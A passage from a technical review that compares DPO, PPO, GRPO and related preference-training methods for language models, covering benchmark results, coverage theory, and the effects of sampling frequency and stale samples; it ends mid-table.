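At 1.5 billion parameters, the best GRPO variant beat DPO by 8.9 points. Li presents this as the advantage of online over offline training, but two other GRPO variants scored 39.6% and 5.2% at that size, both below DPO. At 0.5 billion parameters, DPO beat the best GRPO variant by 1.5 points.

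The ranking of the offline methods also changed with model size. SimPO was the worst of them at 1.5 billion parameters and the best at 7 billion, while supervised fine-tuning went from first to last. *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) had compared 17 algorithms over 3,500 runs, but at only one model size, as Li points out, so it could not reveal such reversals. SimPO's 2-point lead over DPO at 7 billion parameters is uncertain, because repeated DPO runs at 3 billion parameters had a standard deviation of 2 points.

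DPO did much better than PPO in a study of summarisation. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on example summaries. They then trained it on the human comparisons of Reddit summaries that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. GPT-5-nano judged the results against human-written summaries:

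| Fine-tuned on | Tested on | Fine-tuning only | DPO | GRPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Reddit | 59.6% | 89.9% | 62.6% | 44.3% |
| Reddit | News | 36.1% | 58.1% | 58.8% | 59.7% |
| Reddit and news | Reddit | 61.6% | 87.7% | 67.9% | 62.5% |
| Reddit and news | News | 57.3% | 68.5% | 60.7% | 58.1% |

In the first row, PPO made the model worse than fine-tuning alone had. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this partly to PPO's instability, so the 46-point gap between DPO and PPO shouldn't count as typical. DPO's 27-point lead over GRPO is a better comparison.

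The three methods nearly tied on news articles after fine-tuning on Reddit alone. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that offline methods specialise too much in the kind of text they train on, and that online methods are more robust. But when the fine-tuning data included news (last row of the table), DPO did best on news as well, even though its preference pairs still came only from Reddit. DPO lost more of its advantage than the others when the text changed, but it never did much worse than they did.

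In a question-answering test, models trained on preferences from an engineering forum answered questions from a cooking forum. After fine-tuning on both forums, DPO won 58.8% of comparisons with human answers, GRPO 61.3% and PPO 61.4%.

*Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (Bhaskar, Ye and Chen, 2025) compared DPO, PPO and GRPO using the same ready-made reward model and 7,500 real user prompts. All three learned from fresh responses, including DPO, which here sampled its pairs from the policy. GRPO gave the best results overall. Training the models to write out their reasoning before answering helped under all three algorithms. For the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B trained with GRPO, it raised the average chat score from 35.8 to 44.0.

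The models in these studies had at most 8 billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards. In Li's experiments, the ranking of the methods changed between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, so there is little reason to expect any of these rankings to hold for the largest models.

### Why published rankings conflict

Tuning explains some of the disagreement. It affects online methods most, because they have more settings to get wrong, and a bad setting can leave the model worse than it was before training. Published results don't always show whether a method is weak or a run failed. For example, *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reports that DPO beat PPO and attributes this to PPO over-optimising its reward model. PPO does carry that risk, but its severity depends on the reward model, the KL penalty and the length of training.

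The choice of task matters because a method can improve a narrow skill without improving the model more generally. When Li tested the 1.5-billion-parameter models on MATH, a harder set of problems than GSM8K, the spread between methods shrank from 19 points to half a point, and the best GRPO variant fell from first to fourth of five. Much of the difference on GSM8K may have come from learning the expected answer format. The 3-billion-parameter starting model scored 62.9% when the grader accepted any format, but 10.7% when it required the expected one.

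DPO can also outperform online training on tasks that seem suited to online methods. In *Self-Guided Plan Extraction for Instruction-Following Tasks with Goal-Conditional Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a language model learned to write plans for another agent to carry out. The agent succeeded 21% of the time with a DPO-trained planner and 18% with a GRPO-trained one. The paper attributes this to the planner only having to rank plans for the same instruction, whereas the size of the rewards varies between instructions. This explanation is not fully convincing, because GRPO already compares each response with others to the same prompt.

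The starting model can decide the result. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) compares DPO with training directly against a reward, on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Each trained model competed against the original instruction-tuned model, and the win rates below leave out ties:

| Model family | Starting point | Before preference training | DPO | Direct reward |
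|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Instruction-tuned model | – | 46.9% | 72.4% |
| Qwen | After further fine-tuning | 79.0% | 82.0% | 73.8% |
| Gemma | Instruction-tuned model | – | 47.1% | 68.4% |
| Gemma | After further fine-tuning | 50.1% | 54.2% | 75.9% |

For Qwen, DPO performed clearly worst without further fine-tuning but best with it. The fine-tuned model already won 79.0% of its comparisons before DPO, which added only 3 points. Training the fine-tuned model directly against a reward made it worse. For Gemma, direct reward training performed best with or without further fine-tuning.

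Xu and colleagues also found that DPO's results in programming depended heavily on whether the model had first undergone supervised fine-tuning. With a 13-billion-parameter model, DPO solved an average of 0.24% of APPS problems within five attempts when it started from the pretrained model, and 12.8% when it started from the fine-tuned one. PPO's score rose only from 13.8% to 15.1%. A study that skips fine-tuning will therefore make DPO look far worse. In their theoretical explanation, DPO can favour responses that are missing from the preference data, even when the reference policy never produces them.

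The source of the data can matter as much. When the same researchers trained on only one subset of Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, DPO's dialogue reward fell to 0.544, barely above the starting model's 0.532, while PPO reached 0.602. In the safety experiments of Karouzos and colleagues, a model trained with GRPO on the original preference data gave safe responses to 43.9% of cybercrime prompts, compared with 99.8% when a stronger model supplied the preferred responses for both fine-tuning and the reward model.

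A comparison may be unfair even when every method gets the same dataset, because different methods need differently prepared data (*When Data is the Algorithm*, 2025). In *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization*, Alfano, Sapora and colleagues (2024) tested eight offline methods on simulated control tasks whose true reward they knew. Most of the methods struggled when the labels were noisy or the examples varied in quality, and they failed in different ways. The best method on clean pairs may therefore not be the best on the mixed-quality data that developers often have.

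Many rankings rely on judges that may favour long answers. Xu and colleagues asked GPT-4 which response was more helpful and did not correct for length. Arena-Hard, a popular chat benchmark, does not penalise length either. *RePO* (2025) reports that CPO, an offline method, sometimes scored slightly higher on Arena-Hard than the paper's own method, but with answers about 50% longer. Lambert, who worked on *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, noted in Interconnects (2024) that the paper's PPO models scored high on AlpacaEval but were wordy.

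## Which responses the preference data must cover

Experiments have not settled which method is best, but theory gives a reason to expect problems with a fixed dataset. Preference pairs give direct evidence only about the responses they contain, and a trained policy can generate any response, so RLHF and DPO both have to extrapolate. The argument against DPO is that it needs data covering far more responses than RLHF does, because its loss does not constrain the policy on responses outside the data.

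### An unseen third response

Xu and colleagues give a very small example. A prompt has three possible responses. The reference policy gives A and B half the time each and never gives C. The dataset holds a single pair, in which the labeller preferred A to B. If a and b are the policy's probabilities of giving A and B, the reference probabilities cancel and the DPO loss is:

loss = log(1 + (b/a)^β)

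The lowest possible loss is zero, and any policy with b = 0 and a above zero reaches it. One such policy always gives A, and another gives A 10% of the time and C 90% of the time. Both have zero loss because C's probability does not appear in the formula.

The KL-penalised objective rules out this second policy. The policy that maximises the objective is the reference policy reweighted by reward, so C keeps zero probability whatever finite score the reward model gives it.

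Xu and colleagues extend the example into a theorem. If RLHF fits its reward model and optimises its policy perfectly, the resulting policy also minimises the DPO loss on the same pairs, but RLHF could never produce some policies that minimise that loss. DPO can therefore go wrong in every way that RLHF can, and in other ways. The theorem doesn't establish which of these policies training will find. In the researchers' small artificial test, however, DPO raised the probability of one response from 0.11 to 0.23, although that response was missing from the data.

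### The same failure with bounded rewards

Song and colleagues object that the example relies on a labeller who always prefers A, which under the Bradley-Terry model would make A's true reward infinitely higher than B's. It is more reasonable to assume that true rewards are bounded.

The DPO loss doesn't determine how often a policy gives responses that are missing from the preference data. Suppose the data compares only responses A and B, which have rewards of 1 and 0, β is 1, and the reference policy gives each of them half the time. Labellers then prefer A 73% of the time, and the DPO loss is lowest when the policy gives A 2.72 times as often as B. The optimal policy does this by giving A 73% of the time, B 27% of the time and a third response, C, never. A policy that gives A 7.3% of the time, B 2.7% and C 90% has the same ratio of A to B, so it has the same loss.

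Song and colleagues prove the stronger result that DPO can fail even when its implicit rewards themselves, and not just the gaps between them, are nearly right on the reference policy's responses. If the implicit rewards of A and B are both 0.1 too low, each response gets about 90% of its optimal probability. A then has 66.1%, B has 24.3%, and C gets the remaining 9.5%. Since the reference policy never produces C, the KL divergence is infinite, and expected reward minus the KL penalty is minus infinity. IPO has the same weakness because its loss also fixes the ratio between A and B but doesn't constrain C's probability.

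A real language model gives every response a nonzero probability, so the divergence would be large rather than infinite. If the reference policy produced C one time in a billion, the divergence in this example would be about 1.8, compared with 0.11 for the optimal policy. With β at 1, the penalty would still exceed the difference in reward between A and B.

### Global and local coverage

Theorists describe how well data cover a policy by comparing two probabilities. If the reference policy wrote the responses in the dataset, global coverage means that some number C_global satisfies

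π(y | x) / ref(y | x) ≤ C_global

for every policy π, every prompt x and every response y. Local coverage sets a similar limit, C_local(K), but only for policies whose KL divergence from the reference policy is at most K.

The ratio matters because it multiplies errors. If the reference policy gives a response 0.1% of the time and the trained policy gives it 10% of the time, a mistake about that response counts 100 times as much after training as it did in the data. Song and colleagues' main theorems limit how far each method can fall short of the best possible value of the objective:

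- DPO's shortfall is at most of the order of C_global × √ε.
- RLHF's shortfall is at most of the order of C_local(2R/β) × √ε.

Here ε is the average squared error of the rewards on the reference policy's responses, and R is the largest absolute score the reward model can give. The argument of C_local comes from a separate proof that a policy optimised against such a reward model has a divergence of at most 2R/β. With scores between −1 and 1 and β at 0.1, the divergence cannot exceed 20. RLHF therefore needs coverage only of policies within that bound, while DPO has no guarantee without global coverage.

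Global coverage, taken literally, is impossible for language. It must hold even for policies that always give the same response, so the reference policy would have to give every possible response a probability of at least 1/C_global. With 10^1000 possible responses, C_global would be at least 10^1000, and an error bound multiplied by that number is worthless.

DPO works in practice because networks generalise from one response to another, so it is more useful to define coverage by the features of responses. In Song and colleagues' simulation with 100 responses, DPO could favour the best response, though it was unlabelled, because the labelled responses varied in every feature and the features could represent the true reward. The data therefore had global coverage by this definition.

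Adding more preference pairs of the same kind cannot fill a gap in coverage. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* analyses DPO with an unlimited number of pairs and finds that the result still depends on which policy generated the responses, a dependence the original DPO paper left out. According to the paper, a dataset collected in advance is unlikely to provide enough coverage for the most capable models.

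The comparison between the two theorems is open to criticism because Song and colleagues assume a bounded reward model for RLHF but make no such assumption for DPO. They acknowledge that RLHF would also fail in their counterexample if a reward model could give C an unlimited score. They defend the difference by pointing out that developers routinely clip or normalise reward scores, whereas DPO's implicit reward has no natural limit. This describes practice fairly, but it means that part of RLHF's theoretical advantage comes from a safeguard added to the reward model.

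Local coverage can also be poor. A policy with a KL divergence of only 5 from the reference policy could give some response 10% of the time, about e^50 times as often as the reference policy does. A limit on the divergence therefore helps only if the responses the trained policy often gives aren't extremely rare under the reference policy.

### Measuring KL divergence on the policy's own responses

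The KL divergence is an average over the policy's responses, so estimating it requires samples from the policy. In the example where C has a probability of 9.5%, thirty responses sampled from the policy would include C about 95% of the time, while responses sampled from the reference policy would never include it.

DPO does contain a penalty on movement, as *Generalized Preference Optimization* (2024) shows. Write d for the log ratio of the preferred response minus that of the other response. Near the start of training, when d is small, the DPO loss for one pair is approximately:

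0.69 − βd/2 + β²d²/8

The middle term favours a larger gap between the two responses, and the last term penalises movement away from the reference policy. The KL penalty has a similar effect, because its gradient equals the gradient of half the squared log ratio, averaged over responses sampled from the current policy. DPO instead applies its squared penalty to the responses in the dataset.

The two penalties are both zero when the policy equals the reference policy, but they can differ as the policy moves away from it. *Generalized Preference Optimization* measured both on a summarisation task, using IPO's squared loss. With a large β, they rose together, and the KL divergence went from about 0.3 to 30 as the penalty on the dataset went from about 0.03 to 3. With a small β, the dataset penalty grew quickly and became a poor predictor of the divergence. Offline training can therefore control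 the divergence fairly well while the policy stays close to the reference policy. Even then, a small increase in the dataset penalty, which DPO can measure, may still accompany a much larger increase in the divergence.

### HyPO: fresh responses without labels

Song and colleagues designed hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO) to keep the policy close to the reference policy, which DPO alone does not guarantee. Each update applies the ordinary DPO loss to a batch of existing preference pairs. It also samples new responses to the prompts from the current policy and applies a KL penalty to them. These responses need no labels, because the penalty requires only their probabilities under the current policy and the reference policy.

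They tested HyPO on the Reddit summarisation data with two small Pythia models. The table gives averages over three runs, with GPT-4 as the judge:

| Model size (parameters) | Method | Win rate | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

The theory predicts the fall in divergence, which is large compared with the variation between runs. The gain in win rate is less certain for the smaller model, where each method's results had a standard deviation of about 2.5 points. HyPO also kept the larger model closer to the reference policy than DPO did when training ran for five passes through the data instead of one.

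In a chat experiment with Llama 3 8B Instruct, DPO raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 26.0% to 28.4%, and HyPO raised it to 30.7%. On MT-Bench, which scores two-turn conversations out of 10, DPO lowered the model's score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09. The HyPO runs also penalized long responses, unlike the DPO runs, so these results don't isolate the effect of the KL penalty.

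HyPO trains much more slowly than DPO, taking four to five hours rather than one to two for summarisation, and 18 hours rather than three for chat. It still needs no reward model or critic, which saves memory. It scored below published PPO results on summarisation, so better control of the divergence explains only part of RLHF's advantage there. Song and colleagues suggest that a separate reward model may also generalise better.

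### Covering one good policy

HyPO keeps the KL penalty and measures it properly, but Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that the penalty is too weak in both RLHF and DPO. They say a different penalty would let offline training work with much less coverage.

Their example has four responses, two of them rare. One rare response is excellent and the other is bad, but the network can represent only two possibilities: either the first is best or the second is. With 100 preference pairs from the reference policy, neither rare response appears about 13% of the time. The data then fit both possibilities equally well, and training may choose the wrong one. With β at 0.1, the policies come out as follows:

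| Response | Reference policy | True reward | Learned reward | Policy with KL penalty | Policy with Huang and colleagues' penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable, common | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 40.1% | 93.4% |
| Excellent, rare | 0.5% | 1 | 0 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| Bad, rare | 0.5% | 0 | 1 | 59.6% | 2.9% |
| Bad, common | 49% | 0 | 0 | 0.3% | 3.7% |

The KL-penalised policy has an expected true reward of 0.20, below the reference policy's 0.26, because it puts high probability on a response that never appears in the data. Huang and colleagues' policy uses the same mistaken reward but gets 0.47, close to the 0.5 it would get by always giving the acceptable response. Raising β to about 0.22 improves the KL-penalised policy to 0.42. But as the dataset grows, DPO catches up exponentially more slowly, even with the best choice of β.

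χPO replaces the log(π/ref) term in the DPO loss with π/ref + log(π/ref). When a response becomes 100 times as likely as under the reference policy, the logarithm is 4.6, but the added ratio is 100. The extra term therefore strongly discourages moving a lot of probability onto a response that the reference policy seldom gives. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β is 0.1, an optimal policy under the KL penalty can make a response up to about 22,000 times as likely, while under χPO the limit is on the order of 11.

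The χPO policy does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover adequately, a condition called single-policy coverage. Huang and colleagues measure a policy's coverage by the average of π/ref over that policy's own responses. This coverage number is 2 for always giving the acceptable response and 200 for always giving the excellent one. χPO's shortfall relative to either policy scales with √(coverage number / number of pairs). χPO may therefore miss an excellent response that hardly appears in the data, but poor coverage of other responses does not ruin its result.

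Pessimism means treating a response as worse when there is little evidence about it. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025) finds that, for a simple class of models, offline RLHF with pessimism needs coverage of one good policy, whereas DPO needs coverage of all policies because it has no measure of its own uncertainty. Standard RLHF doesn't use pessimism either, and Song and colleagues conjecture that single-policy coverage is not enough for it.

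Theorists have also proved stronger guarantees for well-covered offline data. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) reports that the proven bound on the shortfall under single-policy coverage improved from about 1/√n to about 1/n for n pairs. Ignoring constants, guaranteeing a shortfall of at most 0.01 takes 100 pairs instead of 10,000. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) shows that an existing algorithm comes close to the best possible rate whether the KL penalty is strong or weak, at least when responses share no features.

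These results weaken the claim that all offline training needs global coverage, though DPO and similar losses do need it. χPO requires a network that can represent the best policy under the new penalty, and implicit rewards that stay within limits. Its best β also depends on the data's coverage, which developers don't know.

### How fresh labels improve coverage

All of these analyses treat coverage as fixed, but in iterative and on-policy training it changes because each new policy generates the next set of responses. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* studies DPO with newly labelled responses in every round.

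If the reference policy gives the best response to a prompt 0.1% of the time, only about one pair in 500 contains it. If a first round of training raises its probability to 10%, about one pair in five contains it in the next round. The same number of labels then provides far more evidence about the response, so the second round can bring the policy closer to the optimum, which improves the data again. To make some progress, the first round still needs a number of labels roughly proportional to the coverage number C. Neither offline nor on-policy training can avoid this requirement when it starts by sampling from a poor policy.

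After that, the two kinds of training diverge. To bring the error down to ε, offline training needs about C/ε² labels in the worst case, whatever loss it uses. On-policy DPO needs about C × ln(1/ε). For an error of 0.01:

- Offline: 1/0.01² = 10,000, so about 10,000 × C labels.
- On-policy: ln(1/0.01) = 4.6, so about 4.6 × C labels.

The error in this comparison is the distance between the policy's parameters and those of the optimal policy, not a loss of quality. The KL divergence between the two policies is at most the square of this distance, so an error of 0.01 means a divergence of at most 0.0001, which is more precision than most developers would want. With an error of 0.1, the factors are 100 and 2.3.

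On-policy training also needs at least about R²/ε² labels, a minimum that the simple formula leaves out. Here R limits how far the optimal parameters can be from the starting ones, and the formula's logarithm becomes ln(R/ε). With R at 10 and an error ε of 0.01, the minimum is a million labels. If C is also a million, offline training needs about 10 billion labels and on-policy training about 7 million. If C is only 1,000, offline training needs about 10 million and on-policy training about 1 million. Fresh sampling therefore saves the most labels when the starting policy covers the optimal one poorly.

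The paper also proposes a way to avoid dependence on C. Half of the responses come from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution, chosen in advance so that its responses vary in every relevant feature. In theory, two rounds are then enough. Well-chosen offline data can therefore replace some fresh sampling, but the method requires a separate calculation for every prompt, and the paper's experiments do not test it.

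### The need for accurate new labels

The proof for on-policy DPO assumes that every new label comes from the true preferences. Labels can disagree at random, as in the Bradley-Terry model, but they can't be systematically wrong. Repeated labelling by people might come close to meeting this assumption. A reward model trained once on old pairs does not, because its labels for new responses are extrapolated from those pairs. More rounds then fit the policy more closely to the reward model's labels, including the wrong ones.

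The paper's analysis of reward distillation, in which the policy learns to match the differences between a reward model's scores, shows this limit explicitly. The error bound has one part that shrinks with more samples and another that shrinks with more rounds, but it never falls below the reward model's error. That error is averaged over the optimal policy's responses, which data with poor coverage describe least well. Sampling new responses can therefore solve the policy's coverage problem without solving the reward model's. The convergence theorem supports collecting new preferences, but it does not directly support standard RLHF or iterative DPO with a fixed reward model.

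The experiments nevertheless used fixed reward models as labellers. For summarisation, a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model trained for five rounds on new responses each time, while an offline version made five passes through the first round's responses. Over five repetitions, on-policy DPO made large gains, while offline DPO stopped improving early and got worse after its first pass. The comparison is cleaner than most because the same reward model labelled both sets of responses. But the on-policy version was trained on five times as many distinct labelled pairs, so the experiment does not test the theorem's central claim about how many labels each method needs.

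In the chat experiment where REBEL declined in later rounds, the researchers also trained offline versions. The starting model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 32.0%:

| Loss | Passes or rounds | Offline | On-policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 3 | 41.3% | 45.4% |
| Preference distillation | 3 | 36.5% | 44.0% |
| REBEL | 5 | 33.9% | 42.9% |

Preference distillation trains on the probability that the reward model assigns to each preference, instead of a single winner. On-policy training did better with all three losses, so the benefit isn't specific to DPO. After one round, on-policy DPO was below the offline version's final result, but it moved ahead in the second. This is consistent with later data being more informative, although the proof requires exact labels, which this training didn't have. The reward model was evidently accurate enough on the new responses to be useful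 for a few rounds.

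## Whether and how often to sample from the current model

If fresh responses help only because they improve coverage, a fixed dataset containing the same responses should work just as well. Researchers have tested this by keeping the loss the same and changing only the responses, or the order in which the policy trains on them. For small models, the order matters too. But responses don't have to come from the latest policy, and in some tasks they can be many updates old without doing harm.

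### Online and offline training with the same loss

In 2024, Tang and colleagues used the IPO loss to train policies online and offline on four preference datasets: the Reddit summaries, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, and votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. In place of human judges, they used an 11-billion-parameter preference model to relabel every pair in the datasets and later to evaluate the trained policies.

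Offline training used the relabelled pairs directly. Online training used them to train a preference model, which then labelled pairs of new responses from the policy. The preference model and the policies each had 770 million parameters.

At equal KL divergence from the starting policy, online training generally gave higher win rates than offline training on all four datasets, and its best policies were better than the best offline ones. The lead was larger for summarisation and helpfulness than for the other two datasets. Offline training had some advantages in this comparison. It used the 11-billion-parameter judge's own labels, while online training relied on a smaller model's imitation of them. The researchers also tried many settings for offline training but only one for online training.

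### Why offline training falls behind

An online run produces new responses throughout, so its advantage could come from more varied data. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved all the labeled pairs from an online run and trained a new policy on them. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduced the online run. Training on them in random order worked little better than training on the ordinary offline data, except on the Chatbot Arena dataset. The prompts, responses and labels were identical, so the order must have made the difference. A little shuffling did no harm, but beyond a certain point the results were clearly worse.

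A likely reason is that a pair is most useful when the policy might generate one of its responses. Suppose two responses from late in the online run each have a probability of one in a billion under the starting policy. Training the starting policy on this pair might make the better response several times more likely than the worse one, but the policy would still almost never generate either. The online run trains on the same pair once the policy has begun to generate such responses, so changing their relative odds changes its output.

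Another test fits this explanation. Tang and colleagues had a fully trained online policy write both responses in every pair and the 11-billion-parameter judge label them. Offline training on these much better responses barely improved the starting policy. In theory, IPO should have produced a better policy than the one that wrote the data, but this assumes that every possible response has some chance of appearing in the data. In practice, a trained policy writes only a narrow range of responses.

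Data close to the starting policy helped. Pairing responses from the starting policy with responses from an online policy after 800 updates worked better than pairing responses from online policies after 800 and 4,000 updates. Both kinds of pair contrast a weaker policy with a stronger one, so that contrast alone doesn't explain the difference. The original datasets, which the starting policy had learned to imitate, were also hard to beat.

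Tang and colleagues also considered whether online training outperforms offline training because a separate preference model ranks responses more accurately than a policy does. The preference models were more accurate, with 70% to 90% accuracy on their training pairs, while offline policies peaked at about 70% when the researchers used the policies' implicit rewards to choose between responses. But the more accurate offline policies didn't write noticeably better responses, so a policy can learn to rank existing responses without learning to write better ones. Online policies wrote the best responses of all, even though they ranked the original pairs no better than chance.

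Increasing the policy's size to 3 billion and 11 billion parameters narrowed the gap between online and offline training but didn't close it. On two of the three datasets tested at these sizes, training on the shuffled online data came much closer to matching online training as the policy grew. Larger models may generalise better from responses they would rarely generate, which would make the order of the data matter less.

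The effect of order also depends on the loss. When the model learned only to imitate the better response in each pair, shuffled data worked about as well as online training. Imitation directly raises the probability of even a rare response, whereas IPO adjusts only the ratio between the probabilities of two responses.

On the Chatbot Arena data, training on shuffled pairs performed almost as well as online training, even with IPO, and imitating the better response worked at least as well offline as online. This may be because the starting policy already wrote good answers to these prompts fairly often, but Tang and colleagues didn't test that explanation.

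### When the best responses are rare at the start

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues designed tasks for *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) in which they knew how likely the starting policy was to write the best responses. In one task, shorter responses were always better, so the best response was empty, which the starting policy would almost never write. In another, the best responses were those closest to the average length in the data, which the policy wrote very often. For each task, they trained a reward model on preference pairs and then used PPO to train the policy. Each update used 64 responses, but the policy generated 64 to 256 at a time, depending on the run, so some runs trained on older responses than others.

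When short responses were best, the runs that sampled more often improved faster. When average-length responses were best, sampling frequency made almost no difference, and the runs that sampled most often were sometimes less stable. The researchers then made the first task harder by shortening 95% of the responses in the preference data, so that it no longer resembled the policy's own writing. This increased the advantage of frequent sampling, as measured by the reward model's score.

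Real preferences are probably more like the first task, because labellers tend to favour long answers, and the highest-scoring responses are therefore often longer than a fine-tuned model's usual output. Fresher samples did produce higher rewards in an experiment with a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model and AlpacaFarm, a collection of general instructions.

Training several times on the same responses also makes them out of date, but this did less harm. PPO did about as well with eight updates on each response as with one, probably because of clipping. When the policy was trained to imitate the best of several responses, two updates on each worked better than one, but many more slowed learning by pulling the policy back towards its earlier behaviour.

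The position of the best responses also determined whether training needed negative examples, which are responses that training makes less likely. Offline DPO, which uses them, did much better than imitating the preferred responses when short responses were best, but only about equally well when average-length responses were best.

Negative examples speed up training partly because the probability they remove from bad responses goes mostly to responses the policy already favours. For example, suppose a policy has a separate adjustable score for each response and gives A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%. One large update against C could change these probabilities to 71%, 26% and 3%. The update raises the scores of A and B in proportion to their current probabilities, so A gains probability from B as well as C. Tajwar and colleagues call such training mode-seeking, because it quickly concentrates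 the policy on responses it already favours. Imitation instead spreads probability over all the good responses in the data, which takes longer to produce a large change.

Concentrating on A is a mistake if A is a bad response, but fresh sampling helps to correct it, because the policy will now write A often and the labeller can mark it down. Tajwar and colleagues found that the two techniques worked well together. On both versions of the task that rewarded short responses, DPO on fresh samples beat offline DPO, PPO and repeated imitation.

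On AlpacaFarm, DPO lowered the probability of both responses in a pair, another case of likelihood displacement. DPO raised the preferred response's probability and lowered the other's when used with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and UltraFeedback. UltraFeedback contains responses from several models of different ability. Tajwar and colleagues attribute the different result to the larger model and to the clearer differences between the responses in each pair.

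### Changing the number of updates between samples

Lanchantin and colleagues varied the sampling interval directly, using the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. They trained it separately on mathematics, with an automatic checker, and on chat prompts, with a reward model. The table gives accuracy on MATH500 and scores on two chat benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 (adjusted for length) and Arena-Hard, with GPT-4o as the judge:

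| Method | Updates between samples | MATH500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 47.4% | 32.0% | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | never resampled | 53.7% | 39.4% | 38.2 |
| DPO | 100 | 58.9% | unstable | unstable |
| DPO | 10 | 57.2% | 61.1% | 43.0 |
| DPO | 5 | – | 58.5% | 49.8 |
| DPO | 1 | 58.7% | 62.8% | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1% | 59.1% | 54.3 |

In mathematics, sampling every 100 updates worked as well as sampling before every update. The four methods that used new samples scored within 2 points of one another, with standard errors of just over 1 point each, and all four beat offline DPO by at least 3.5 points. Some of that lead may come from updating the reference policy, which the DPO runs with new samples did and the offline run did not. GRPO kept its reference policy fixed and did about as well as those DPO runs, though with a much weaker KL penalty.

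The chat results are better evidence about sampling, since all the DPO runs used the same settings and a fixed reference policy. Online DPO beat offline DPO by 23 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 12 on Arena-Hard.

Sampling every ten updates was nearly as good as sampling every update on AlpacaEval 2, but 7 points worse on Arena-Hard. With an older judge, GPT-4-1106, the Arena-Hard scores were almost the same, at 59.4 and 60.1. Sampling every five updates did about as well on Arena-Hard as sampling every update with both judges. An interval of ten may therefore be slightly too long for chat.

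These intervals are all short compared with those in ordinary iterative DPO. The chat runs made up to 1,500 updates, so sampling every ten updates could mean up to 150 rounds. The results support occasional sampling, but they do not show that the three rounds common in iterative DPO would be enough.

The small amount of data partly explains why chat training failed at 100 updates. Lanchantin and colleagues used only 1,000 chat prompts and 32 per update, so the policy went through every prompt about three times before it sampled again. In mathematics, 100 updates used 6,400 of about 260,000 problems. The mathematics runs also used a much larger value of epsilon, an optimiser constant that makes updates smaller when gradients are weak, and the researchers found that increasing it made sudden failures less common. With other settings, chat training might have worked at the longer interval.

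One risk of training on new samples is that the policy's answers become less varied. In mathematics, entropy fell sharply when DPO and GRPO used new samples, meaning that the policy became much more certain of each next token. A policy with low entropy tends to write very similar answers to the same problem, so it has fewer chances to find a better one. Adding a reward for entropy did not reliably fix this. Offline DPO showed no such fall, but the researchers could have missed one because they measured entropy on the sampled responses, which in offline training all came from the starting model.

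Entropy fell less in chat. Lanchantin and colleagues suggest this is because reward-model scores vary continuously, while a checker marks each answer either right or wrong.

Faster training and a fixed reference policy each made the mathematics runs more likely to collapse into very short answers. In stable runs, answers gradually became longer.

### Asynchronous training and stale samples

Strict on-policy training has to wait for new responses before every update, and Lambert points out that one long answer can hold up a whole batch. Asynchronous systems save time by generating responses and training at the same time, but the policy has changed by the time it trains on those responses.

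*Asynchronous RLHF* (Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues, 2024) measured how much delay different methods could tolerate. The experiments trained a 410-million-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts and used the scores of a 6.7-billion-parameter reward model as the ground truth. Each run made 256 updates, and the policy generated enough responses for between 1 and 64 updates at a time. At the longest interval, it therefore generated new responses only four times.

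PPO did almost as well when it sampled every two updates as when it sampled every update, but its win rate fell as the interval grew. At a given KL divergence, however, the win rate was about the same for every interval, so the older samples only slowed PPO's progress. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, fully offline training gave lower win rates than online training even at equal KL divergence.

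PPO performed best when every sample was fresh, but online DPO was much more robust to delay. At an interval of 64 updates, only online DPO still learned a reasonable amount. Online DPO trains on two responses per prompt, whereas PPO and RLOO used only one in these runs. To test whether this explained the difference, Noukhovitch and colleagues trained another policy to imitate the better of two responses, and it also did badly with old samples. They suggest that DPO is more robust because it directly contrasts a good response with a bad one.

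Larger policies lost less performance when trained on older samples. With online DPO, a 410-million-parameter policy was clearly worse when new samples were drawn only every 16 or 32 updates, while a 2.8-billion-parameter policy stayed close to its best result even at 64. Using a larger reward model did not have this effect.

Noukhovitch and colleagues then built an asynchronous system in which training was always one batch behind generation. The delay did no measurable harm with online DPO. A chat model based on Llama 3.1 8B won 57.2% of comparisons with human-written answers, the same as when it was trained synchronously. On the math benchmark GSM8K, a 1-billion-parameter model scored 52.6% with the delay and 52.2% without it.

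### Why the learning rate matters

The number of updates is only a rough measure of how stale a sample is, because a higher learning rate moves the policy further with each update. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, varied the learning rate and the sampling interval together. They trained Llama 3.2 models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on mathematics, using GRPO with no extra correction for staleness. Many runs improved at first and then suddenly collapsed. The table gives the number of updates before the collapse, which was the same for both models:

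| Learning rate | Sampling every 8 updates | Every 16 | Every 32 |
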